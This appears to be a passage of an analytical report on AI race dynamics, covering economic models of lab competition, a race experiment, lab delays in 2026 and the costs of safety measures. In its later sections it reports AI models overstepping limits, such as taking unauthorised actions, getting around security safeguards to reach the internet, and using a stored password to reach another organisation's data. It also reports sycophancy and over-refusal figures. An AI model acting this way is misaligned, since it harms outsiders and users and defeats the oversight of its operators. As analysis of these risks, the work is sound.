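Gan's result about the number of labs also depends on how he divides the hazard. In the table, each of *N* labs creates 1/*N* of it, so a new lab adds no hazard of its own and the risk rises only because every lab goes faster. Gan also tries keeping each lab's hazard fixed as others join. By his formula, the hurdle is then 7.5% for two labs, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five, so each new lab after the third makes the others slightly more careful, somewhat as in Polborn's model. The total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates, because more labs can fail.

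His model leaves out the revenue labs earn from serving customers. That revenue might slow labs down, because computing power spent on research can't also serve paying users. The model also keeps each lab's research share fixed, so a lab can't race early and become careful later.

### What audits and shared findings would change

Some proposals, such as the White House Accord, would make labs do more safety work without limiting their speed. Gan uses his model to estimate how much such measures could achieve.

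If every lab had to use 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%, the risk with three racing labs would fall from 75% to 54%. But the labs would respond by increasing capability research from 50% to 75% of their computing power, which is all they would have left. If they also had to follow a common rule on speed, the risk would be about 4%.

Audits might instead make safety research more productive. In one of Gan's cases, better methods would reduce the risk from 75% to 63% if the labs kept to their old pace, but the labs speed up, so it falls only to 66%. Across the cases where productivity improves, faster racing cancels between 26% and 34% of the gain. Gan doesn't model how well auditors do their work, so his figures describe only the effect of more or better safety research.

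He finds that labs could also slow to the pace of a common rule under a policy where every lab immediately published everything it learned about making models more capable. Each lab's research would then move all the labs forward together, so a lab that went faster would create danger for itself without improving its chance of winning.

This is consistent with the finding by Armstrong and colleagues that information can be dangerous. Teams in their model learn how far ahead a rival is but not how to catch up, while labs in Gan's model receive the rival's discoveries.

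Real publication would work much less well than this. Even a short delay would give the lab that made a discovery a head start, and labs would be tempted to keep their best work private. The findings would also reach foreign developers, which Gan leaves out. His result covers only the danger of losing control of AI, not the danger that criminals and terrorists could use the same findings. Publishing open weights wouldn't meet his condition either, because a company can release a model without explaining how it was made.

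### Releasing too early, or waiting for someone else

A company can research at a sensible pace and still release a product before it is ready. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models when companies release their AI, using two companies and two periods. Each company can release its AI in the first period and find out at once whether it is safe, or test it privately and release it in the second. A company that releases first keeps a larger share of the market.

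Suppose, using invented numbers, that two companies have AI products with a 20% chance of being unsafe. The products are so similar that either both are safe or neither is, and a period of testing would reveal which. A safe product earns 1 in each period, and an unsafe one costs its maker 5 before it is withdrawn. If only one company releases early and its product is safe, it keeps 80% of the market in the second period. If both release at the same time, they split profits and losses equally. The table shows what a company can expect to earn.

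| | Rival releases early | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| Company releases early | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Company waits | 0.16 | 0.40 |

Each company earns more by releasing early, whatever its rival does. Both therefore release early and earn 0.30, although they would have earned 0.40 if both had waited. If early release secured only 60% of the market, both would wait.

Similarity between the products makes the problem worse. If one product's safety were unrelated to the other's, the companies might both wait or both rush, depending on what each expected the other to do. When the products are similar, a company with a safe product probably has a rival with a safe one too, so it gains more by claiming customers first. Similar methods mean fewer separate accidents, as noted earlier, but they also give companies a reason to hurry.

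Competition can also make companies too slow to release products. If testing is unreliable and the products are very similar, releasing one is the best way to learn whether they are safe. Each company would rather its rival went first, because it could then copy a success or avoid a failure. Choi and colleagues find that one or both companies may hold back even when they would earn more in total if both released. As the risk increases, companies first rush, then wait for each other, and eventually reach a point where neither would release in the first period even if they were cooperating.

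"Too slow" here means too slow to maximise the companies' combined profits. Choi and colleagues find that waiting is usually best for society when a failure could do great harm to the public, unless the benefits in the second period count for a great deal.

A monopolist avoids both problems but may still release at the wrong time for society. Its incentives match society's only if its share of the cost of a failure equals its share of the total benefit. For example, if consumers gain $4 for every $1 of profit, the company receives a fifth of the benefit, so it should have to pay $20 billion for a failure that costs society $100 billion. It releases too readily if it would pay less than that, and is too cautious if it would pay more.

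A company can't pay more than it owns, so none could pay an adequate share of the damage from a catastrophe that killed millions of people. A selfish company would therefore probably take too much of this risk even if it had no rivals. Choi and colleagues also assume that a company can withdraw a dangerous product after one period and stop the harm. This assumption fits a faulty product better than an AI that has escaped human control.

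### What survives a change of assumptions

In most of the models, competition makes developers take more risks than they would if they could decide together. The effect of adding more rivals differs from model to model.

| Model | Going from two developers to five | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues, capabilities public | Riskier | More teams mean a smaller lead |
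| Armstrong and colleagues, capabilities private | Riskier or safer | Only weak teams take chances |
| Polborn | Each is more careful | All share one danger threshold |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Riskier | Safety and speed use the same resources |
| Gan | Riskier | A head start wins customers from every rival |

Choi and colleagues consider only one or two companies, so they can't settle how the number of competitors affects safety. Emery and colleagues also study just two teams, but in their model the advice about secrecy depends on how decisive the race is. The claim that extra resources can make developers either safer or more dangerous rests on one model, by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues.

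Merging labs until only two remain is therefore hard to justify from these models alone. Going from five labs to two reduces the risk from 81% to 53% in Gan's main example but increases it from 32% to 42% in Polborn's more competitive one. Merging them into a single lab looks better in both, but only because neither model includes the danger that a sole developer would misuse its power. The models also assume that a sole developer understands the risk and responds sensibly to it, unlike the careless monopolist in the opening section.

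The benefit of reducing the reward for coming first depends much less on the assumptions. A smaller reward lowers the risk whether the reward comes from enmity, a decisive contest or a larger market share. In Gan's main example, halving the contest sensitivity cuts the risk with three labs from 75% to 49%, slightly more than removing one lab would. The main exception is when companies are already waiting for each other to go first, because a smaller reward would give them even less reason to release anything.

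## What happens when one lab slows down and its rivals do not

Most of the models in the previous section compare labs that all race with labs that all obey a common rule. Neither case covers a company that slows down on its own. How much its caution improves safety depends on whether its rivals also slow down, carry on as before, or speed up to take its place.

### One slow lab among three

Gan models this case with his three racing labs. Each spends 50% of its computing power on capability research, and the risk of catastrophe is 75%. He then fixes one lab's share at a lower level and calculates what the other two would do.

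| Slow lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if one lab slows | Risk if all three slow equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

In the bottom row, one lab almost stops its capability research. Its rivals slow down only a little, and the lab achieves only about 27% of what a common rule would achieve at the same pace.

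Most of that improvement comes from the slow lab's own systems. Gan assigns each lab a third of the total hazard, and the slow lab's third nearly disappears. By his formula, that alone would lower the risk to about 61%, even if the rivals stayed at 50%, so their slowing accounts for only the last four points. They have little reason to slow further, because they are still racing each other. The slow lab is barely a competitor, since at 0.06% it would finish about four years after them.

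A smaller slowdown might even make the rivals go faster. When one lab slows slightly, each rival becomes more likely to win the commercial prize, which affects it in two ways. It has more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason for caution. But if it was one of several contenders, it is now nearer to being the favourite, and a month's head start improves its odds by more than before. Gan finds that the first effect is stronger, and the rivals slow down, if

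Π/B > *N*(*N* − 2).

Here Π is the value of the prize, *B* is what each lab keeps whether or not it wins, and *N* is the number of labs. If the ratio is below *N*(*N* − 2), the rivals speed up. The condition applies to small slowdowns among evenly matched labs.

When one of two labs slows down, its rival does too, however small the prize. With three labs, the rivals slow down only if the prize is more than half of everything the labs have at stake. The prize has to be more than two-thirds with four labs and more than three-quarters with five. In Gan's main example, which has three labs, the prize is exactly half, so a slight slowdown by one lab has no effect on the others. With four or five labs, a prize of that size would give the rivals a reason to speed up.

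Gan may underestimate what a careful lab can do. The slow lab he describes gives its spare computing power to customers instead of safety research, and it doesn't discover a safety method that its rivals could use. Supporters of a careful leader are counting on such a discovery. Polborn's model, however, implies that one lab's caution achieves nothing, because the danger in that model depends only on the most reckless developer.

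Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful, since companies in their model become more careful when they believe a competitor is committed to caution. But it may be hard for a company to convince its competitors of that commitment. Gan finds that if his three labs merely promised to keep to the pace set by a common rule, each would gain by breaking the promise.

### When two firms can keep to a safe pace

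Gan's labs choose a speed once and stick to it, so they can't reward a rival for holding back or punish one that doesn't. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two profit-seeking firms that watch each other and can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, slower than the firms' top speed. A disaster that would end both firms' profits is possible only if the more advanced firm goes beyond what safety knowledge can handle.

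Suppose, with invented numbers, that developing AI at full speed raises a firm's profits by 20% a year, that a rival at full speed lowers them by 10%, and that safety knowledge advances at half of full speed. If both firms slow to half speed so that safety knowledge can keep up, each gives up 10 points of growth from its own work but gets 5 points back because its rival is slower too. Slowing together costs each firm about 5% a year and is worthwhile if racing carries a yearly risk of disaster above that 5%. A firm that slows down while its rival races gives up the 10 points and gets nothing back, so the risk would have to be above 10% for slowing alone to be worthwhile.

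In general, the two cutoffs are (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, where *g* is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of full speed, α is the growth a firm gains from developing at full speed, and β is the growth it loses when its rival does.

Below the lower cutoff, the firms race. Above the upper cutoff, racing forever is not stable, because a leading firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. Between the cutoffs, both racing and restraint are stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

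When restraint succeeds, the leading firm stays within the safe limit while the second firm races to catch up, and then both advance only as fast as safety allows. When it fails, the second firm catches up and keeps racing. Because the second firm races at first in both cases, an observer can't tell which is happening until that firm has caught up. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down and gets no cooperation ends up only about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced throughout. That is a small loss for finding out what a rival will do, although the leader in the example has only a small lead to lose.

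The firms can also restrain each other by threatening to race permanently if either exceeds the safe pace. Fudenberg and Koh show that, below the upper cutoff, this threat works whenever both firms would earn more from restraint than from racing.

A greater danger makes cooperation easier, because the firms lose more by racing. Cooperation is also easier when the firms are patient and safety improves faster. Rapidly growing profits make it harder. If the growth rates in the example were ten times as high, the cutoffs would be ten times as high too, and the firms would keep racing at levels of danger where firms in a slower-growing industry would stop. Starting late can also make cooperation harder, because if AI is already far beyond what safety knowledge can handle, the firms may lose more by waiting for safety to catch up than by continuing to race.

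### Capabilities that rivals can't see

The analysis so far assumes that each firm can see how advanced the other is. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between building a model and releasing it, to allow for models that labs keep in-house. A firm can race in secret during this delay. If the delay is long, a cheating firm builds a large lead before its rival finds out, and it keeps that lead when the rival starts racing too.

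The next table shows the longest delay at which the firms could still keep to a safe pace. It continues the invented example, with a discount rate of 15% a year and a danger that stays constant once AI passes the safe limit.

| Yearly risk of disaster from racing | Longest delay |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | They race even with no delay |
| 5.5% | 1 year |
| 6% | 2 years |
| 7% | 4.7 years |
| 10% or more | Any delay |

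The delays are this long only because profits in the example grow slowly. If growth, risk and discounting were all ten times as high, the one-year limit would shrink to about five weeks, much less than the time Anthropic kept Mythos in-house.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator such as METR, working inside each firm, could shorten the delay by reporting on unreleased models. The usual reason for having evaluators is to check a company's safety work, but they would also let its rivals slow down without fearing that it was racing in secret.

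The model has only two firms, and four or five would probably be harder to restrain. Safety knowledge also improves at the same rate whatever the firms do, so a firm that pauses can't use the time to speed it up. The model is pessimistic in one respect, because the firms count only their own lost profits. If they also cared about the harm to everyone else, they would be more willing to slow down.

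### A race experiment

Economic models assume that companies work out their interests correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people actually behave in a simplified race. They recruited participants online and paired them, and each person played a company developing a technology. The main analysis covers 338 participants in 172 pairs.

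In every round, each participant chose safe or unsafe development. A safe choice moved the company forward by one step and an unsafe choice by one and a half. An unsafe choice also earned 2 to 2.4 units immediately, compared with 0.6 to 1 for a safe one. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, and the two participants split the prize if they were level.

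However, a winner who had taken risks could lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 90% group, two participants who always chose unsafe could expect about 7 units each from a race of average length, while two who always chose safe could expect 59 each. People in that group still often chose unsafe.

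Neither of the main predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han registered in advance came true. Participants with a maximum risk of 90% chose the unsafe option about as often as those with a maximum risk of 60%, and participants' general willingness to take risks didn't predict their choices. The findings about rivalry come from a later, exploratory analysis of 2,888 choices.

The clearest of these findings is that participants tended to copy their opponents. If a participant had just played safe and was level in the race, an unsafe choice by the opponent multiplied the participant's odds of choosing unsafe in the next round by about 1.8. For someone otherwise equally likely to choose either option, that raises the chance of an unsafe choice from 50% to about 65%.

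Participants who were behind also took more risks. After a round in which both had played safe, each step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This result is much less secure, because it is only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.048) and is no longer significant (*p* = 0.113) if the analysis leaves out each participant's first-round choice. For people who had just played unsafe against a safe opponent, the estimate is reversed, with those ahead taking slightly more risks. The paper's title therefore overstates the evidence that falling behind drives unsafe development.

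Even the copying may not be cause and effect, because each choice depends on everything that happened earlier in the race. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading their figures as the effect of one round on the next.

Participants were also more likely to switch to safe after their opponent had played safe, so if people do copy their rivals, a careful lab might set an example. But going first may put that lab at a disadvantage. Fernández Domingos and Han simulated a population of players in which more successful strategies spread. With strong competition between strategies, starting safe and then copying the opponent did best only when the maximum risk was 90%. When it was 60%, starting unsafe and then copying did best.

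The experiment also differs from the real race because a reckless participant could lose only their own winnings, while a reckless lab could harm its rivals and everybody else. Labs may therefore have less reason to be careful than the participants did.

### The delays of autumn 2026

In early June 2026, Anthropic called on frontier labs to slow down together. The company did not pause on its own, as The Next Web pointed out, and it released Claude Fable 5 four days later. By the end of November, it had postponed a major training run, though its rivals had not promised to do the same.

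| Date | Company | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Announced a two-week pause in part of its training, after the Hugging Face attack |
| About 1 September | Anthropic | Disclosed that it had paused some training after Claude took unauthorised actions |
| 12 September | Anthropic | Promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company |
| September | OpenAI | Delayed training its most powerful models |
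| 18 November | Google | Released Gemini 4 Neon |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Announced a pretraining delay and a 14-day wait before using new models for capability research |
| 30 November | OpenAI | Proposed common limits on the most capable AI |

The pauses of late summer came just after both OpenAI and Anthropic had trouble with models exceeding their limits, so they may not have been a case of one lab following another. Fortune (2026) reports that both companies had endorsed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter within hours of its publication in July, and that some people in the industry credited the letter with the pauses. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), Anthropic wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its closed test environments. It moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and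 privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing new features.

Two companies that have similar accidents in the same season will pause at about the same time, even if neither is reacting to the other. OpenAI's delay in September also followed an accident. Lotz reports that one of its internal models got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet.

Anthropic's November delay is a better example of unilateral restraint, because Amodei said that no incident prompted it. The company had planned to begin pretraining its next model in November but put this off until January, a delay of six weeks or more. According to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*, it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety and security by then. It also postponed full internal use of one frontier model and paused the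 general release of new ones.

Anthropic used the time to work on safety and security. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees, including some of its senior technical leaders, to safety and security projects. It had also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

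The policy proposal that OpenAI published on the day of the announcement didn't include a new delay to match Anthropic's.

Google had released Neon 12 days earlier. Building a frontier model takes months, so Google can hardly have built it in response to a delay Anthropic had not yet announced. The release shows that Google carried on while others were holding back, but it isn't evidence that Google sped up because they did.

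In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company that is behind races to catch up whether or not it will later cooperate, which is another reason not to read too much into the release of Gemini 4 Neon. According to Gigazine's *「Gemini 4 Neon」が好調なGoogleがAIモデルへの支出額でAnthropicを抜きOpenRouterで首位に*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that Neon scored about as well as Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 on coding tasks. If Google has roughly caught up, its next decision is more informative than the release. A company willing to cooperate would hold back its next large pretraining run, while a racing company would start it as soon as it could. Outsiders can't easily see which Google is doing.

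### Whether customers moved to Google

If customers leave a lab that slows down, its rivals have an obvious reason not to follow it. A widely repeated figure from November seems to show this happening. Zonebourse's *Google bouscule la domination d'Anthropic dans l'IA* (2026) reports that users of OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to several hundred AI models, spent more on Google's models than on Anthropic's for the first time that year. A month earlier, Google had received about a quarter of their spending on the two companies.

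The figure covers a single Sunday, which can't establish a trend and is probably a poor guide to what businesses buy. OpenRouter's users can also change models much more easily than a company that has built its software around one supplier.

Anthropic's position looks much stronger in broader figures. Menlo Ventures estimates that Anthropic receives 55% of what large companies spend on access to AI models through APIs (connections that let other software use a model), compared with 9% for Google, according to Zonebourse. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so it isn't a neutral source. On Vercel's developer platform, Anthropic took 65.1% of spending in July, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic becomes the 'Apple of AI' as it grabs most revenue*. That was before the autumn delays and among different customers, so comparing it with OpenRouter's Sunday figure wouldn't measure a loss.

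Customers may also be slow to leave. Menlo Ventures' *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* (2025), a survey of 150 technical leaders, found that only 11% of teams had changed supplier in the previous year. Yet OpenAI's share of the business market fell from 50% in 2023 to 25% by mid-2025. In a fast-growing market, a company can evidently lose much of its share while keeping most of its customers, because new spending goes to its rivals.

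*Gemini Usage Hits All-Time High, Gemini 4 Neon Crosses 100 Trillion Tokens* (NDTV Profit) quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as saying that Neon processed more than 100 trillion tokens in about two weeks and that daily users of the company's coding platform rose by more than 60%. Google didn't say how many of these users were paying or whether any had come from Anthropic.

If there was a shift, the pretraining delay probably didn't cause it, because postponing a training run from November to January only affects what Anthropic can sell later. Neon's price is a simpler explanation. Google charges 25% less for it than Anthropic charges for Claude Opus 5.5, according to Zonebourse, and Gigazine reports that it costs about half as much per coding task as the comparable Claude models. Anthropic's pause in releasing new models could have driven some customers away sooner, but nobody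 has published figures that separate this effect from that of Neon's lower price.

### Which promises rivals copied

Rivals were quicker to match Anthropic's promises about oversight than its delays. In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators whether or not anyone else did. Altman then pledged that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). Musk wrote only that "Dario is right" and made no commitment for his company.

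Amodei gives hiring as an example of his "race to the top." When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do this, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He acknowledges that the method works best for the leading company, but that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. Amodei has an interest in this account being true, and he doesn't name the companies or practices.

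This kind of pressure probably works best on practices that barely slow a lab down. A lab can admit evaluators and still train its next model on schedule, while a six-week delay uses up a large part of its lead. Even access for evaluators is easier to promise than to provide. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, but thezvi complains that the labs have not given evaluators the full access they were promised, which suggests that Altman's pledge is not yet as meaningful as it sounds.

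If Fudenberg and Koh are right, evaluators could still make it easier for companies to match each other's later delays, because each company would have better evidence that the others were also holding back. The evaluators would need to tell rivals something about a company's pace of development, not just report privately to the company that gave them access.

Anthropic had held back before, with the first Claude in 2022. In Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*, Amodei says that the company feared starting an arms race, that "probably the world gained a few months", and that Anthropic lost its lead in consumer AI as a result. No rival held back in return, but rivals could hardly be expected to match restraint over an unreleased product. The 2026 delay was public, so other companies could respond to it.

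Critics suspect that public caution is partly advertising. Quartz called Amodei's January 2026 essay a "positioning statement" and noted that Anthropic updated Claude the day he published it. The same suspicion applies to the training delay months later, because Anthropic had gone public only weeks before announcing it. Its shares rose by about 10% on the day of the announcement, according to Global News, although they had been volatile since the listing and other news may have moved them. Global News also took the short wait of 14 days as a sign of pressure from investors.

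The delay could be useful even if its motive were commercial. If looking careful attracts staff, customers and investors, other companies have a selfish reason to copy it, which is how Amodei hopes to influence them. But a delay that helps a company's reputation is weak evidence that the company would accept a serious loss for safety. Anthropic would provide stronger evidence by keeping its promise to extend the delay beyond January if its safeguards aren't ready, especially if Google has started training a successor to Neon by then.

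## What caution costs in product quality and revenue

The safety tax is the performance, time or money a developer gives up to make a system safer. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists extra spending on testing and research, and the possible loss of the advantage of being first. A careful company's product may also do less, as when a self-driving car has a speed limit. The company may also refuse to build something profitable, such as a facial recognition system that threatens civil liberties.

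AI companies have published figures for some of these costs. For others, their accounts allow only a rough estimate.

### Six weeks of delay

Epoch AI's index has recently risen by 14 to 15 points a year, so six weeks of normal progress is about 1.7 points. In September 2026, the top two developers were about 2 points apart. If the leader had made no progress for six weeks while the second developer continued at the normal rate, the leader would have lost almost all of its lead. If the second developer had stopped instead, it would have been nearly 4 points behind, or about three months of progress.

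Postponing a pretraining run should set a company back less than this, because the company can keep improving the models it already has. But if AI assistance doubled the pace of progress, six weeks of progress would amount to more than 3 points.

It is hard to say how much a point on the index adds to sales. The median record-holder keeps first place for only about seven weeks, so a six-week delay could decide whether a new model is the best available when it goes on sale. But Askell and colleagues point out that being first isn't always an advantage. Later companies can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and some economists argue that this is often a bigger advantage than being first.

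### What new models earn

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before first selling shares to the public, gives some idea of how much revenue depends on new models. Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*, reports that models no more than six months old bring in over 80% of current revenue. Customers clearly switch to new models quickly, but many would keep using the older ones if Anthropic released nothing for six months, so it wouldn't lose 80% of its revenue.

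Anthropic's customers can also cut their spending quickly. Most of its revenue comes from customers who pay by usage, and its five largest customers provide about a quarter of the total, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026).

Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) puts Anthropic's revenue at $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $16.8 billion in the third. If revenue kept growing at that rate and a six-week delay pushed all of the growth back by six weeks, each quarter's revenue would be about 16% lower than without the delay, or $2.6 billion in a quarter like the third. This is probably an overestimate, because some of the growth comes from customers finding new uses for models already on sale.

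Anthropic told investors that it had delayed pretraining a new base model by more than a month to protect its models from theft, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). The company warned that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors. Companies list almost every conceivable risk in IPO filings, so the warning doesn't show that Anthropic expected a large loss.

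Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, from about 147% to 45%, but caution may have had little to do with it. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* attributes the slowdown mainly to several versions of Claude Opus disappointing users while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. Understanding AI also considers whether demand is nearing saturation. If thezvi is right, revenue depends heavily on how a company's models compare with its rivals', and a safety measure that made them noticeably worse would be expensive.

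A company that delays training also has to keep paying for its computers. thezvi quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that Anthropic owes around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it can't cancel. That averages $5–7 billion every six weeks.

Those computers needn't sit idle, however, because Anthropic can move computing power between research and customers. According to its filing, demand has historically exceeded what it could supply. Postponing a large training run could therefore increase revenue for a few weeks, because the company could serve customers whose usage it would otherwise have had to limit. It would lose revenue later, when its rivals had newer models to sell.

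### Computing power and staff moved to safety

Anthropic has said that about 6% of its research computing power went to safety in one week of 2026. News reports sometimes describe this as 6% of all its computing power, which would be considerably more. If research used half of the company's computing power, for example, safety would get 3% of the total.

Even 6% of Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure would be affordable. The company spent $8.95 billion on them in the first half of 2026, or 55% of its revenue, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (2026), so 6% would be about $540 million, or a little over 3% of revenue.

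OpenAI made a larger promise in 2023, when it pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to aligning superintelligence, spread over four years. Fortune reported the following year that the team responsible never received that much, according to people familiar with it. The pledge was also smaller than it sounded because it excluded computers OpenAI acquired later. If a company's computing power doubles every year, a fifth of what it has today will be only 1.25% of what it has in four years.

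In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic moved about 250 of its roughly 5,300 staff, or about 5%, to safety, security and related work. That proportion understates the loss to its other work if those people were unusually hard to replace, as the senior technical leaders among them may have been.

### Refusals and filters

Over-refusal, in which a model declines harmless requests because its safeguards are too broad, is the part of the safety tax that users see most directly. XSTest measures it by asking innocent questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer. Anthropic's model card for Claude 3 (2024) reported that Claude 2.1 wrongly refused about 35% of them and Claude 3 Opus about 9%. The questions are deliberately tricky, so users would have seen far fewer refusals in ordinary work.

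Developers have also found alternatives to refusing outright. For GPT-5, OpenAI replaced some refusals with what it calls safe completions, in which the model tries to give as useful an answer as it safely can. For example, it might explain the general chemistry of an explosive without giving a recipe.

Filters that run alongside a model add to the cost of running it because they need their own computing power. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters that check what users ask and what the model answers, mainly to block help with chemical and biological weapons. In an automated test, 86% of attempts to trick an unprotected model succeeded, compared with 4.4% when the filters were on. An early prototype was too expensive and refused too many harmless requests, but later versions cost much less.

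| Version of the filters | Harmless requests refused because of them | Extra computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 0.38% | 23.7% |
| January 2026 | 0.05% | about 1% |

Most of the saving came from checking in two stages. The first filter uses little compute and screens every conversation, passing only the suspicious ones to a second filter that uses more compute. The first filter can partly rely on calculations the model already made while writing its answer.

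Anthropic's accounts show that it spent at most 27% of its computing budget, or about $2.4 billion, on paying customers in the first half of 2026. If the filters had covered all of that use, the earlier version would have cost up to $570 million and the later one up to $24 million. These are Anthropic's measurements of its own product, but a fall this large suggests that the cost of safety measures today is a poor guide to their cost next year.

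Refusals also affect some users much more than others. An average refusal rate of 0.05% hardly matters to someone drafting emails, but a virologist or a security engineer may run into the filters every day. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic launches new AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports that the two products are the same model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards for cybersecurity and life sciences work. Anthropic sells Mythos only to organisations it has vetted, so a security firm that fails the vetting can't buy the version it needs, even if the average refusal rate is very low.

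### Models kept from sale

In 2026, each of the three leading American developers restricted or withheld a model that it could have sold more widely.

| Model | What the developer did |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic limited it in April to certain government agencies, banks and major software providers |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google announced it on 30 September with restricted initial access |
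| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI shelved its planned October release |

Anthropic's restriction on Mythos gave software companies time to find and fix security holes before criminals could use a similar model to exploit them. Two months later, Anthropic released Fable to the wider market, with most of Mythos's abilities but with cybersecurity tasks blocked. Anthropic therefore lost perhaps two months of general sales, and after that mainly the customers who wanted the blocked tasks. The US government also restricted both models in June. It lifted the limits on Fable after Anthropic added better filters, so in this case Anthropic gained revenue from caution because it could sell Fable again.

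None of the three companies has published an estimate of what it lost. The loss depends partly on whether the next model is also delayed. Suppose a model sells well for six months before a successor replaces it. If the company releases the model two months late and the successor arrives on time, the company loses two of those six months of sales. If the successor is also delayed by two months, the model gets its full six months, but rivals have two more months to overtake it.

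Longer testing is a milder form of restraint. Anthropic released no new version of Fable or Mythos between early September and November, and tested version 5.2 for longer and in more ways than before. Its head of research product management, Dianne Penn, told reporters that "Pacing is not like pausing." After the wait, customers got a new Fable that was faster and cheaper than the old one.

### When a safer model is a better product

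OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because in internal tests it sometimes did things it wasn't authorised to do, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Reuters. A model like that is a bad product as well as a dangerous one. A company that asks an AI agent to tidy up its customer database doesn't want the agent to change passwords or copy files elsewhere, even if that would finish the job sooner.

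Safety research can also be product development. In one of Anthropic's own tests, an early version of a model was given an impossible task. It kept trying, found a stored password and used it to gain administrator access to another organisation's system, where it changed settings and obtained someone's personal data. Anthropic found no evidence that its models were deliberately trying to escape human oversight. A business would still be unwilling to give such a model access to its computers, so work on making it stop at the right point serves both purposes.

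Amodei has made this argument for Anthropic as a whole. In an interview described in Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), he said that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, and that such models are also necessary to avoid disaster. But according to Business Today's *‘Resist shutdown, conceal info’*, the company's draft prospectus called the returns on its safety spending unclear, although it also said that building trustworthy AI was a shared responsibility and "that the market will reward it."

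Anthropic has done very well commercially so far, but many of its customers may have wanted a good coding model rather than a cautious developer. As agents work for longer without supervision, reliability should become more valuable, because a customer can check one answer much more easily than a thousand actions. This part of the safety tax may therefore shrink, or caution may even become profitable.

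### A model that flattered its users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that people had liked in tests but turned out to be unsafe. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later said the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it.

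OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong. The company had added a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often approve of answers that agree with them, and the new signal weakened an existing one that had limited flattery.

The update did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release even when other measurements looked good.

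If OpenAI had listened to the testers, it would have given up a version that looked better by its usual measures of quality. Users who preferred that version would have received some of the benefit of caution. Users' approval of a single answer is therefore a poor measure of whether a product is good for them over months of use.

Public complaints helped get the update withdrawn, so the market did some good here. But users noticed the flattery because it was sometimes absurd. A model that encouraged bad decisions more subtly might have kept its high ratings and its customers.

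### Harms that fall on other people

Askell and colleagues explain that companies have a commercial reason to make products safe if buyers can tell which ones are safe and will pay more for them. Unsafe products also lead to lawsuits, bad publicity and stricter regulation. These incentives prevent some AI failures much better than others.

| Failure | Who suffers | Would customers notice? |
|---|---|---|
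| An agent deletes its user's files | The customer | Yes, usually at once |
| A model flatters its user into a bad decision | The customer | Often not, and they may enjoy it |
| An agent breaks into another company's system | An outsider | Perhaps not until the outsider complains |
| A model helps a stranger make a biological weapon | The public | Not from using the product |
| AI systems escape human control | Everyone | Too late to choose another supplier |

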